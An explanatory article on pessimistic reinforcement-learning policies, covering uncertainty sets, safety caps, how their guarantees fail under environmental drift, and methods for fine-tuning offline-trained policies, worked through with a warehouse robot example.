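# Adapting pessimistic policies safely after deployment

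## What a pessimistic policy is and what its guarantee covers

A pessimistic policy is a decision rule that does as well as possible in the worst environment its designers think it might face. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards, and it matters most where trial and error would hurt someone, as in medicine or driving. The designers have records of past behaviour that fit several accounts of how the world responds to actions, and they choose the policy that does best under the least favourable account. If the real environment matches one of these accounts, the policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as it would under the least favourable one.

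### States, actions, reward and cost

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the policy selects an action using a rule that assigns each state either one action or a probability for each possible action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and a reward follows. For a robot that carries parcels through a warehouse, the state could be its position and load, the action could be a choice of route, and the reward could be for delivering a parcel.

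*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines the return of a policy as the expected sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops at any given step, so a discount of 0.9 corresponds to a process that lasts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 steps on average. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward. A critic is a learned estimate of the return that follows a given action in a given state.

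A constrained Markov decision process represents safety by attaching a cost to each step as well as a reward. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as maximising expected discounted reward while keeping expected discounted cost at or below a fixed number d, the safety cap. Keeping the cost separate, rather than subtracting it from the reward, stops a policy from offsetting harm with high performance. The cap applies to an expectation, so a single unlucky run can have a discounted cost above d without violating the constraint.

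### Why fixed data call for pessimism

Offline reinforcement learning means learning from a fixed set of recorded transitions, without being able to try new actions. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that has medical records but cannot rerun the treatments.

Training sets the critic's estimate for an action to the recorded reward plus the discounted estimate for the action the current policy would take next. If the records don't contain that next action, its estimate is an extrapolation, and some extrapolations are too high. Training also moves the policy toward the actions with the highest estimates, and therefore toward these errors. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) points out that online learning corrects them, because the policy tries the overrated action, gets less reward than estimated,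 and the critic's estimate falls. With fixed data this correction doesn't happen, and each error feeds into the next round of estimates.

Levine and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that Kumar and colleagues published in 2019. Kumar's team ran soft actor-critic, a standard learning method, on recorded data from a simulated running robot. The learned policy's return first rose, then dropped sharply as training continued. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the drop, which distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting.

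Errors also compound once the policy acts. Suppose each recorded state is labeled with the best action, and a policy trained to copy the labels errs in a fraction ε of those states. Over H steps, the best available bound on its mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead the policy into states missing from the records, where it keeps making mistakes. If the learner can collect labels in the states its own policy reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the second bound is about one mistake, while the first is about 100, which is useless because the policy only takes 100 steps.

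Chance alone can mislead, even in a problem with no states. Suppose the records hold 1,000 trials of one action, with an average reward of 0.5, and two trials of a rival action, both of which paid 1. Picking the action with the higher average means picking the rival because of two lucky draws. If we subtract from each average a penalty of one over the square root of the number of trials, the well-tried action scores 0.47 and the rival 0.29. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this kind of error spurious correlation and prove that a suitable penalty removes it from the policy's shortfall. The penalty cannot remove the shortfall caused by missing data. If the records contain no data from the states that the best policy would visit, no method can recover that policy without further assumptions.

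Online learners usually do the opposite and add a bonus to uncertain actions, so that the policy tries them and learns. Jin and colleagues' penalty is the same bonus with its sign flipped. A pessimistic policy therefore avoids the experience that could show its caution is unnecessary. This is harmless while no new data are coming in, but becomes a handicap after deployment.

### Worst cases and penalties

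Designers put pessimism into practice in two forms. One is the worst case over an uncertainty set, the set of environments they consider possible when they certify the policy. They estimate the transition probabilities from the records, then admit every alternative within some margin of the estimate, with a narrower margin where they have more observations. The policy they want maximises the lowest return over the set:

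max over policies π of ( min over environments P in the set of R(π, P) ),

where R(π, P) is the return of π in P. With a safety cap there are two worst cases to take. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) maximises the worst-case reward subject to a limit on the worst-case result for safety, and the environment that is worst depends on the policy under examination.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build the set from a probability distribution over candidate world-models instead of from confidence intervals. They update the distribution on experience and keep the most probable models until together they hold more than a fraction β of the probability. At β = 0.95, the policy guards against the worst model in the top 95% of the probability. A larger set is more likely to contain the true model, but its worst member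 can also be worse, and a policy built around an absurdly bad environment may do very little. They cite an experimental finding by Gaskett (2003) that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Finding the worst member of the set can also be hard. Grand-Clément proves that for a general set, even a convex one, evaluating the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard, which in practice means intractable for large problems. The problem becomes manageable when the set is rectangular, meaning that the transitions out of each state can vary independently of those out of every other state. But a rectangular set can include environments that are known to be impossible. If a warehouse floor is equally slippery everywhere, its grip is one unknown number, but a rectangular set built around it also contains floors on which every aisle has a different grip.

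The other form is the penalty on uncertain actions, as in the example of the two lucky draws. To support a proof, the penalty Γ(s, a) must, with high probability, be at least as large as the error in the estimated one-step update for all states s and actions a at once. Designers subtract it from estimates of reward and add it to estimates of cost. Wendl and colleagues use both forms together. They define the worst-case cost over all plausible models of the environment, but it is intractable to compute, so they instead add to the cost of each step a multiple of the model's uncertainty about that step. They prove that the result is an upper bound on the worst case. A well-sized penalty therefore gives the same kind of estimate with less computation, though the estimate is somewhat looser.

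### The warehouse robot

The later sections will also use this example. A warehouse robot has a discount factor of 0.9. Each collision has a cost of 1, and the safety cap is d = 1. At every step, the robot slips with probability p. On the fast route, 80% of slips end in a collision, compared with 40% on the slow route. The robot delivers more parcels on the fast route, so the designers would like to use it.

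The fast route has an expected cost of 0.8p per step, and the discount weights on the steps add up to 10, so the expected total is 8p. The designers conclude from their records that p is at most 0.1, so the uncertainty set is every slip probability from 0 to 0.1. Cost rises with p, so the worst case is p = 0.1, where the total is 0.8, below the cap of 1. A certificate is a proved or statistically tested statement that a policy meets a safety requirement in every environment of the uncertainty set. The robot's certificate is "the fast route costs at most 0.8 for every slip probability up to 0.1." The slow route would cost at most 0.4 over the same set.

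### Three promises that sound alike

Papers on safe learning use "guarantee" in at least three senses, and a reader who confuses them will expect protection that nobody has offered.

A guarantee like the robot's caps expected total harm (the "cost") at a limit d. Wendl and colleagues prove such a guarantee for a policy that keeps learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cap holds in every episode, where δ is a small failure probability the designers choose. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the designers already have a cautious policy that meets the cap in every environment of the initial set.

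A guarantee relative to a baseline policy concerns performance, in that the new policy will be no worse than a known, acceptable one. Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of their agent's policy approaches at least that of a mentor, a human or trusted policy that the agent can defer to. This holds in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes. In a separate safety theorem, they prove that with probability 1 − δ the agent will not itself cause certain kinds of event that have never happened before.

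The remaining guarantee is a lower bound on value. Designers can compute the worst-case return over the set in advance, and if the set contains the true environment, the true return cannot be lower. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) notes this of its own method, and *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) proves the analogous result for a value function learned from fixed data.

Meeting a safety cap, matching a baseline and having a correct lower bound on performance are separate properties, and none implies the others. A robot that never leaves its dock has no collisions and meets any cap, but it delivers nothing and falls short of every working baseline. If the slow route is the baseline and the test compares only deliveries, the fast route passes even though it doubles the expected collisions. A correct lower bound on deliveries can contain no information about collisions.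 It can also be useless, since "at least zero parcels" is correct for any robot.

### The condition behind all of them

All three promises usually rest on the same two claims: the true environment lies in the set with probability 1 − δ, and if it does, the policy does what the certificate claims. Grand-Clément gives the argument for the lower bound as an exercise. Suppose the set comes from random observations of a fixed true environment P⁰. Whenever the set contains P⁰, the return in P⁰ is at least the minimum over the set, because P⁰ is one of the environments in the set. So the probability that the promise holds is at least the probability that the set contains P⁰.

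The same step works for a cap, with the maximum cost in place of the minimum return. For a baseline promise, the new policy's return must be at least as high as the baseline's in every environment of the set.

The δ therefore bounds only the chance that unrepresentative data lead to a set that excludes the true environment. Designers who build many sets from independent records with δ = 0.05 should expect up to one in twenty of the sets to miss the true environment. This figure doesn't include the chance that the environment was in the set last month but has since changed and is no longer in it. Jin and colleagues require that the recorded data come from the same process in which the policy will be judged. They call this assumption minimal, which it is if the environment doesn't change. Cohen and Hutter allow environments that depend on the entire history and so may change over time, but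 the true environment, including its changes, must be among the models the agent considers from the start.

A pessimistic policy can learn within those limits. Grand-Clément gives an example with two actions, one of which always leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0. The designers do not know which is which. In the worst case, a policy without memory can do no better than choose between the actions with equal probability on every visit, which has a value of about 2.37 at a discount factor of 0.9. A policy that chooses at random once, observes the result and then always takes the better action has a worst-case value of about 4.29. One observation is enough because the environment, though unknown, never changes.

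The guarantee can fail under drift, a change over time in how the environment responds to actions or in what it rewards. Suppose the warehouse gets a new floor. The old records describe the old floor, and the robot can learn the new slip probability only by driving on the new floor. If that probability is above 0.1, the robot has no certificate for the fast-route trips that supply the measurements. How can a deployed policy adapt when the data it needs come only from acting in the changed environment, where its guarantee may no longer hold?

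## How the guarantee fails when the environment changes

A pessimistic policy's guarantee usually holds while the environment varies within the uncertainty set. If the environment drifts smoothly out of the set, the guarantee holds only until the drift uses up the policy's margin below the safety cap. A sudden change can use up any margin at once. The policy's own actions can also change the environment, in which case the data behind the guarantee may describe conditions that no longer hold after deployment.

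### Change inside the uncertainty set

Suppose the warehouse floor is damp on some days, so that the slip probability varies between 0.02 and 0.09. The robot's certificate still holds because no step on the fast route has a cost above 0.08, which keeps the discounted total within the certified 0.8 regardless of the order of dry and damp days.

Grand-Clément proves a general version for rectangular sets, in which the model can vary independently at each state. The changing environment can be treated as an opponent who sees the current state and picks the worst member of the set at every step. If the policy looks only at the current state, the opponent faces a Markov decision process, which always has an optimal strategy that makes the same choice on every visit to a state. The opponent gains nothing by switching, so the worst case over changing environments equals the worst case over fixed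 ones.

Without rectangularity, the guarantee can fail when the environment changes. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, a single action, and a reward of 1 whenever the state stays the same. One member of the uncertainty set always sends the process to state A, another always sends it to state B, and the set also contains every mixture of the two. At a discount of 0.9, any fixed member gives a return of at least 4.98, but an environment that alternates between A and B gives a return of zero while using only members of the set. A worst case computed over fixed members of such a set therefore gives no guarantee when the environment switches between them.

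Policies that learn which environment they are in also depend on that environment staying the same. In the earlier example of two actions with unknown effects, the policy that learned from a single trial had a worst-case value of about 4.29. If the environment may swap the two actions between visits, that policy's worst case falls to 0.45, because after the first visit the environment can always make the chosen action the bad one. Choosing at random on every visit still guarantees 2.37, and Grand-Clément shows that no policy can guarantee more.

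### Smooth drift out of the set

The certificate covers only floors with a slip probability of up to 0.1, so it no longer applies once the probability rises above that. The remaining protection is the gap between the fast route's worst-case cost of 0.8 and the cap of 1. How long that gap lasts depends on how fast the cost of a fixed policy can change.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, give a bound for environments that stay fixed during an episode and change between episodes. If the changes from one episode to the next are small, the expected return of any policy moves by at most L per episode, where

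L = γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ).

Over n episodes, the return changes by at most nL. R_max is the largest absolute reward from a single step. ε_R is the largest change in the expected reward of any action in any state. ε_P is the largest change in the transition probabilities of any action in any state, measured by summing the absolute changes over all next states. For example, moving 0.01 of probability from one next state to another gives ε_P = 0.02, because both probabilities change by 0.01.

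The reward term is ε_R/(1 − γ), because each step's expected reward can be off by ε_R and the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). The transition term is larger because a changed transition puts the policy in a different state, and the policy may then follow a different path for the rest of the episode.

The proof bounds the change in return from each episode to the next separately, over all n episodes. The return equals 1/(1 − γ) times a weighted average of rewards, where each state's weight is the discounted share of time the policy spends there. A change in the environment can alter the rewards, which moves the average by at most ε_R. It can also alter the shares of time, and a known result limits their total change to γ ε_P / (1 − γ). Since rewards are at most R_max, this second effect moves the average by at most γ ε_P R_max / (1 − γ). Adding the two effects and multiplying by 1/(1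 − γ) gives L.

Chandak and colleagues show that their bound can be exact, using an example with one action and a discount factor of 0, so only the first step counts. In one episode, that step always gives a reward of +1. In the next, it gives +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, so the expected return falls from 1 to 0.8. Both ε_R and the bound are 0.2, which equals the fall. However, a discount factor of 0 removes the transition term from the formula, so the example shows exactness only for the reward term.

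*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the transition term is too large. The usual proof allows another ε_P of probability to be misplaced at every step, without limit, although the total can never exceed 1. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the distributions of states the policy would reach in the two environments. At least a fraction 1 − ε_P/2 of that overlap remains after each step. For rewards between 0 and 1, this gives the smallest possible bound, and they construct a pair of environments that attains it.

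### The robot's margin

The same bound applies to costs, with collisions in place of rewards. Suppose the slip probability starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.01 per episode. If a slip can cause a collision but never changes where the robot goes next, ε_P is 0 and ε_R is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. Then L = 0.08, so the margin of 0.2 lasts two episodes. The fast route's cost is 0.96 after two episodes and 1.04 after three, which exceeds the cap.

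If a slip can also push the robot into a different aisle, with ε_P = 0.02, the transition term is 0.9 × 0.02 / 0.01 = 1.8 per episode, nine times the margin. Lobel and Parr's formula reduces this to about 0.83, which is still four times the margin. The rate of change alone is therefore not enough to rule out the robot breaking the cap after one episode, though neither figure predicts that it will. After five episodes the looser bound is uninformative, because it allows a total cost above 10, the cost of a collision at every step.

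A fallback policy, a conservative policy that takes over when the learning policy may break the safety requirement, also loses its guarantee, though later. The slow route costs 4p in total, so it meets the cap up to a slip probability of 0.25. If slips only add cost, the slow route stays within the cap for 15 episodes of drift, and in the sixteenth the robot has no certified way of making deliveries. If slips also redirect the robot, one episode can add 0.83, which exceeds the slow route's margin of 0.6, so the bound does not certify the fallback either. A system that relies on a fallback policy still has to account for how recently that policy was checked.

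One response is to keep old certificates on file and continuously check the drift since each was issued, using a certificate only while an upper bound on that drift is smaller than its margin. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) describes this method, which the section on renewing the guarantee discusses.

Slow drift can be harder to handle than fast drift because it is harder to detect. If an episode lasts ten steps on average, the robot needs roughly 580 steps, or 58 episodes, before a slip rate of 0.125 differs from 0.1 by two standard errors, but the fast route breaks its cap in the third episode.

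Chandak and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated recommender system whose users' interests changed with the seasons. They ran a standard safety test, which assumes a fixed environment and aims to accept a worse policy no more than 5% of the time. It made no such errors without drift, but it accepted a worse policy in 19.8% of cases at the slowest drift and 11.9% at the fastest. Faster drift made the returns noisier, so the test less often reached the confidence needed to replace the old policy. The section on testing new policies covers the forecasting test they built in response.

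### Abrupt breaks

A drift rate is useful only if the environment changes gradually. If someone spills oil overnight and the slip probability jumps from 0.05 to 0.4, the fast route costs 3.2 and the slow route 1.6. Both exceed the cap on the first morning, and there was no sign of the change in earlier records. The drift formula still applies in principle, but when a state's transitions change completely, ε_P reaches its maximum of 2 and the bound becomes 180, which is uninformative because the cost can never exceed 10.

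Methods that extrapolate a trend also fail when the environment changes abruptly. Chandak and colleagues exclude such jumps from their guarantee, giving as examples a damaged robot, upgraded sensors and a completely new task.

However, a break is easier to notice. Four slips in ten steps would be ordinary on the oily floor, but on a floor with a slip probability of 0.1, four or more would occur in about one episode in 80. The robot has already had its collisions by then, so detection limits the damage but cannot prevent it.

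In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) removed a leg from a simulated running robot, later restored it, and told the learner when each change happened, so it did not have to detect the changes itself. Existing methods still generally failed to stay safe and keep their earlier skills at the same time. In another simulation study, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), safety constraints fixed in advance reduced violations but were still vulnerable to large changes in the environment.

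### Change that the policy causes

So far the floor has changed independently of what the robot does. Suppose instead that fast driving wears away the floor's coating, so that each episode on the fast route raises the slip probability by 0.01, while the slow route does no damage. The designers' records, collected while the robot drove slowly, correctly put the slip probability at no more than 0.1. The designers certify the fast route on that basis, but the records become out of date once the robot starts using it.

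This kind of change can also use up the safety margin of the fallback, the slow route. After 16 fast episodes, the slip probability is 0.26 and the slow route also exceeds the cap, though it would have stayed safe if the robot had always used it. A comparison with a baseline can miss this harm. If the designers compare the two routes after ten fast episodes, the slow route's cost is 0.8 because the floor is already worn. It would still be 0.4 if the robot had only driven slowly.

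*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats transitions and rewards as functions of the deployed policy. It proves that repeatedly deploying a policy and retraining on the resulting environment converges to a stable policy, one that is optimal for the environment it produces, if the environment responds smoothly and the training objective includes a regularising term. A stable policy need not be the best one, because a different policy might produce a better environment. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier performative reinforcement learning methods all aimed only for stability. Convergence to a stable policy also does not guarantee that the deployments along the way are harmless.

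The environment may also take time to respond to a new policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this gradual adjustment. A short trial in such an environment shows only part of the eventual effect, so a policy can pass the trial before most of the wear has happened.

Much of the theory of changing environments leaves these cases out. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) points out that this theory typically assumes a bounded amount of change that does not depend on the policy, and Chandak and colleagues (2020) make a similar assumption. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) allows change from outside, change caused by the system, or both, but assumes that the way the environment changes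 is itself fixed. For example, if each fast episode wears the floor by the same amount, past wear can predict future wear.

### Why every method needs an assumption about change

Chandak and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that any method needs assumptions about how the environment can change. If the environment can change arbitrarily, a policy's future performance can be anything between the best and worst possible outcomes, regardless of the data.

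Suppose the robot works in one of two warehouses with identical histories up to tonight, when the floor freezes in one of them. The slip probability there rises from 0.05 to 0.9, while in the other warehouse it stays at 0.05. Any method that learns from these histories must choose the same policy in both warehouses, but the fast route has a cost of 0.4 without the ice and 7.2 with it. More data doesn't help, because a longer history can be identical in both warehouses too.

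A promise to do no worse than a baseline holds under any change in the environment if the method never replaces the baseline, but then the method never improves on it. A promise to stay below a safety cap can fail even then, because the frozen baseline reaches 3.6 on the slow route, which is above the cap. Keeping the robot in its dock would help only if we also assume that nothing will run into it there.

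The loss in performance depends on how much the environment changes. *Optimistic Policy Optimization is Provably Efficient in Non-stationary MDPs* (2021) studies a learner's total shortfall in reward compared with using the best policy for each episode. In the hardest environments, the shortfall grows at least in proportion to Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3), where T is the number of steps and Δ is the total amount of change. If Δ grows in proportion to T, so does the shortfall, and the learner's average performance stays below that of the best policies. This is a worst-case result. Change that grows in proportion to time can also be predictable, as when a floor wears by the same amount every week, and a designer who knows the pattern can plan for it.

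Knowledge that a trend will continue has to come from outside the data. Chandak and colleagues suggest checking a proposed trend with goodness-of-fit tests, but these can only detect a trend that fits the past badly.

### Buying time with a larger set

Designers can prepare for drift by certifying the policy against a larger uncertainty set from the start. The environment then takes longer to drift outside the set, but the policy's general performance suffers, as *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) points out.

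The safety cap applies to expected cost, so the robot can mix routes by choosing one at random at the start of each episode. If slips only add cost, the largest permitted share of fast episodes is the smaller of 1 and 1/(4p) − 1, where p is the highest slip probability in the set. The table assumes that the true slip probability starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.01 per episode.

| Highest slip probability in the set | Largest share of fast episodes | Episodes before the floor leaves the set |
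|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | all | 2 |
| 0.15 | two thirds | 5 |
| 0.20 | one quarter | 10 |
| 0.25 | none | 15 |

This restriction applies from the robot's first day, even if the floor never gets worse. At 0.25, the robot gives up the fast route entirely in return for a guarantee that covers 15 episodes, and any larger set would rule out the slow route too. To use the fast route in some episodes again, the designers would need fresh data from the floor showing that its present condition is better than the worst one in their set.

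## Fine-tuning an offline-trained policy with new data

The simplest way to use new data is to keep training. In offline-to-online fine-tuning, the designers deploy the policy they learned from the records, add its new experience to the training data, and continue updating both the policy and its critic. This often produces a better policy in the end, but it often makes the policy worse first, and starting with a strong policy doesn't prevent this. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cal-QL* that in earlier work, policies from more effective offline methods tended to fine-tune worse, even on the same task.

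Researchers call the fall at the start initial unlearning. It comes from the way a pessimistic critic scores actions.

### How conservative Q-learning scores actions

Much of this research builds on conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues published in 2020. Write Q(s, a) for the critic's estimate for action a in state s. Ordinary training moves it toward a target, the recorded reward plus the discounted next estimate. CQL adds a penalty and looks for the Q that minimises

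α × [ average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions ] + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

where the averages run over the recorded states. The squared term is the ordinary training. The bracket pushes down the estimates of actions the policy likes and pushes up those of actions in the records, and the designers set the strength of the push with α.

If the critic were a table with a separate entry for every state and action, setting the derivative to zero would give

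Q(s, a) = target − α × ( π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1 ),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes the action and β(a|s) is the action's share of the records in that state. Take α = 1. An action that makes up 1% of the records and that the policy would choose 10% of the time loses 9 points. An action that the policy chooses exactly as often as the records do loses nothing, and one that it chooses less often gains. The penalty therefore depends on how far the policy departs from recorded behaviour, whatever the true value of the action.

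Real critics are neural networks, which have no separate entry for each action, so lowering one action's estimate also lowers the estimates of similar actions. Nakamoto and colleagues find that the resulting values can be far below the true return of any real policy. They expect this most often with narrow datasets, which cover few situations, and attribute it to the network's approximation errors.

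### Why the policy gets worse first

Low estimates of action values do no harm as long as all of them are low, because the policy only compares actions with one another. Online experience corrects only some of the estimates, which can distort the comparison.

Suppose a familiar action is truly worth 5, but the pessimistic critic estimates its value at 2. Every other action has a lower estimate, so the policy takes the familiar one and earns 5. After deployment, the policy occasionally explores, and one of the new actions it tries is truly worth 3. Trying it raises its estimate to 3. This is higher than the familiar action's estimate of 2, so the policy switches to the new action and earns 3 instead of 5.

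The critic estimates the new action correctly but underestimates the familiar one, which the policy no longer takes, so new data doesn't correct the error. If the learner still trains on the old records, they will gradually raise the estimate. Otherwise it stays too low until the policy happens to try the familiar action again. Each decision in the meantime loses 2 points, so 1,000 decisions lose 2,000.

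Nakamoto and colleagues observed this in a simulated robot that had to pick up an object while ignoring a distractor. Four offline methods all began fine-tuning at about half the best possible score. CQL's score dropped, then recovered as the critic's estimates rose to the true scale. The other three, which restrain the policy in different ways, avoided the drop but improved slowly.

Nakamoto's team removed the penalty at deployment by training with CQL and then switching to soft actor-critic, which has no pessimism. The average score over eleven tasks fell from 42 to 29, on a scale where 100 is the highest possible return. The result depends heavily on the task: the score on one kitchen task fell from 71 to 0, while scores on two medium-size mazes rose from the mid-60s to 98.

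### A floor under the critic

Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), proposed by Nakamoto and colleagues, keeps CQL's value estimates from sinking too far. It needs a reference policy whose value the designers can compute without a critic. This is usually the policy that produced the data, since adding up the rewards that followed a state gives its value V(s) directly. Cal-QL's only change to the CQL formula is in the term that pushes down the values of the policy's actions, where it replaces Q(s, a) with the larger of Q(s, a) and V(s). Once an estimate is below V(s), lowering it further no longer reduces the penalty, so the penalty stops pushing it down.

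In the example, suppose the recorded returns from this state average 4. The familiar action's estimate then stays near 4, and the new action, at 3, doesn't replace it. But if the recorded returns average 2.5, the floor is 2.5, and the policy still switches to the worse action. The floor keeps the policy from becoming worse than the reference, but not from becoming worse than it already is. The gap between the reference and the current policy is large exactly when offline training has produced a policy much better than its data.

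The experiments are consistent with this explanation. In a maze where the records all came from one scripted route, CQL's score dropped at the start of fine-tuning and never recovered, while Cal-QL's didn't drop. With varied records from the same kind of maze, the floor almost never took effect and the two methods performed alike. Across the eleven tasks, Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 to 90 and CQL's from 42 to 71. Cal-QL had the best final score on nine of them.

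Nakamoto and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, which is how far the deployed policies fall short of the best policy in total over K rounds. They split each round's shortfall into two parts. The underestimation part is the best policy's value minus the critic's highest estimate, and the overestimation part is that estimate minus the value the current policy achieves. After the switch in the example, these are 5 − 3 = 2 and 3 − 3 = 0, so all of the loss comes from estimates that are too low. Pessimism keeps the overestimation part small, and the floor limits the underestimation part.

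The bound guarantees, with high probability, that regret grows no faster than a multiple of √K, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. But it limits only the total loss. After 10,000 rounds, the total can be as high as 100 times some constant, and all of it can fall in the first rounds. The bound is therefore not a safety certificate, which would cover every episode. The proof also applies only to an idealised version of the method, and it assumes a fixed environment because the "best policy" used for comparison has to stay the best.

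### Old data, new data or both

Cal-QL keeps training on a mixture of old and new experience. RLPD (Ball et al., 2023) relies on the old data even more. It does no offline training, starts from a network with random weights, and fills every training batch with half recorded and half new transitions. On benchmarks it often beat methods that started from a pretrained policy. It would be a strange choice for a deployed system, because it discards the certified policy and would put a robot controlled by an untrained network in the warehouse.

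Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, tested what offline data contribute once a good policy exists. When they removed the data during fine-tuning on a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL), a method that learns only from actions in the data, fell almost to zero and stayed there. Cal-QL's success rate fell, recovered, and then hardly improved on its starting point. Zhou's team distinguishes unlearning, a drop from which the policy may recover, from forgetting, in which the benefit of pretraining is practically lost.

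The collapse has been traced to a "downward spiral" in the critic. Suppose a familiar action earns 0.5 and leads to a state worth 5. At a discount of 0.9, the action's true value is 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5, but the pessimistic critic estimates it at 2. The deployed policy reaches next states slightly different from the recorded ones, and the critic may value those at only 1. The training target is then 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so the first real experience pulls the estimate for a good action from 2 toward 1.4. The lower estimate then reduces the targets for earlier states. If the CQL penalty stays on, it lowers the estimates of unseen actions as well. Continued training on the offline data would keep the critic's estimates from falling this way, but without that data nothing does so until the policy has already changed.

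Their remedy, warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL), proceeds in this order:

1. Freeze the pretrained policy and let it act for 5,000 steps, storing the experience without updating anything.
2. Discard the old records.
3. Train the policy and the critic on new experience only, with a standard online algorithm that has no pessimism and makes several updates for each step.

The frozen phase gives the critic data from the states this policy visits, before any update changes the policy. Zhou and colleagues found that 5,000 warm-up steps worked better than the same number of old transitions. When they kept the warm-up but continued with Cal-QL instead of the standard algorithm, learning was much slower. In their comparisons, WSRL matched or beat both RLPD and methods that kept all the old data.

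A further test used a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into a frame. The policy trained offline on about 17,000 transitions succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 18 minutes of fine-tuning, including 11 minutes of warm-up, it succeeded in all 20. A method based on RLPD succeeded in none after 50 minutes. The test covered only one task on one arm, with 20 attempts per method, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

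WSRL doesn't prevent the initial drop. Zhou and colleagues say that it recovers quickly and that some unlearning may be unavoidable. Where the reward is sparse, for instance, a slightly different action can turn success into failure.

Apart from its effect on the critic, the frozen phase lets the warehouse robot measure the floor while running the certified policy, whose certificate holds if the floor is still in the uncertainty set. With a constant slip probability of 0.1, 5,000 steps would put the estimate within about 0.01 of the true value. But 5,000 steps take 500 ten-step episodes, and on the floor that wears by 0.01 per episode, even the slow route breaks the cap in the sixteenth episode. A warm-up this long therefore assumes that the environment has stopped changing.

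### Re-estimating the critic before the first update

Designers can repair the critic before collecting new experience, instead of relying on that experience to correct it. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents a three-stage method for this, meant to be applied after any offline algorithm.

One approach first keeps the offline policy fixed and trains a new critic for it on the offline data, with no pessimistic penalty. Dropping the penalty is less dangerous here because a pessimistic policy has been trained to stay close to the data. The error bound assumes that the policy visits no state-action pair more than C times as often as it appears in the data. The bound grows with C and shrinks with more data.

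The new critic has roughly the right scale, but it may rank actions differently from the policy. When Luo's team updated the policy with such a critic, performance fell sharply and didn't recover. Their method therefore aligns the critic with the policy. It uses the estimate for the policy's most likely action as an anchor and lowers any other estimate that exceeds a ceiling based on the policy's probabilities. In the version for soft actor-critic, an action's ceiling is the anchor minus a weight times the logarithm of the most likely action's probability divided by that action's probability. Suppose the most likely action has an estimate of 5 and a probability of 90%, while an untried action has an estimate of 6 and a probability of 1%. With a weight of 0.2, the untried action's ceiling is 5 − 0.2 × ln(90), or about 4.1. Its estimate now starts below that of the most likely action, so when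 a trial shows that it is worth 3, the policy has no reason to switch.

They then fine-tune with a term that discourages the policy from moving too far, the kind of constraint that trust-region theory makes precise. The weakness is that alignment treats the offline policy's preferences as reliable. If the floor has changed since the records were made, the new critic and the offline policy would both reflect the old floor.

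### How long to stay pessimistic

These results are mixed. Removing the penalty badly degraded CQL policies in Nakamoto's experiments but helped in Zhou's. Keeping the old data seemed essential in one comparison and harmful in another. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2026) argue that the best approach depends on whether the pretrained policy or the behaviour recorded in the offline data is better at the start of fine-tuning.

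They measure the average return J of each and call the higher one the prior level. Two quantities then describe a fine-tuning run:

- **Stability** is the lowest return reached during the run minus the prior level, or zero if the return never falls below that level.
- **Plasticity** is the highest return reached during the run minus the lowest.

If the prior level is 0.6 and the return falls to 0.4 before climbing to 0.9, stability is −0.2 and plasticity is 0.5. Their sum, 0.3, equals the improvement by definition, so the match is not evidence about learning. A deeper fall also raises plasticity. For example, a run that falls to zero before reaching 0.9 has a plasticity of 0.9. Stability is the more useful measure for anyone responsible for a deployed system.

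Fine-tuning should work best when it stays close to whichever is better, the pretrained policy or the offline data. If the policy is clearly better, methods that preserve it through a warm-up or a continuing offline penalty should perform best. If the data are better, methods that replay them should perform best, and resetting the network, as RLPD does, may also help. If the two are about equal, the choice of method should make little difference.

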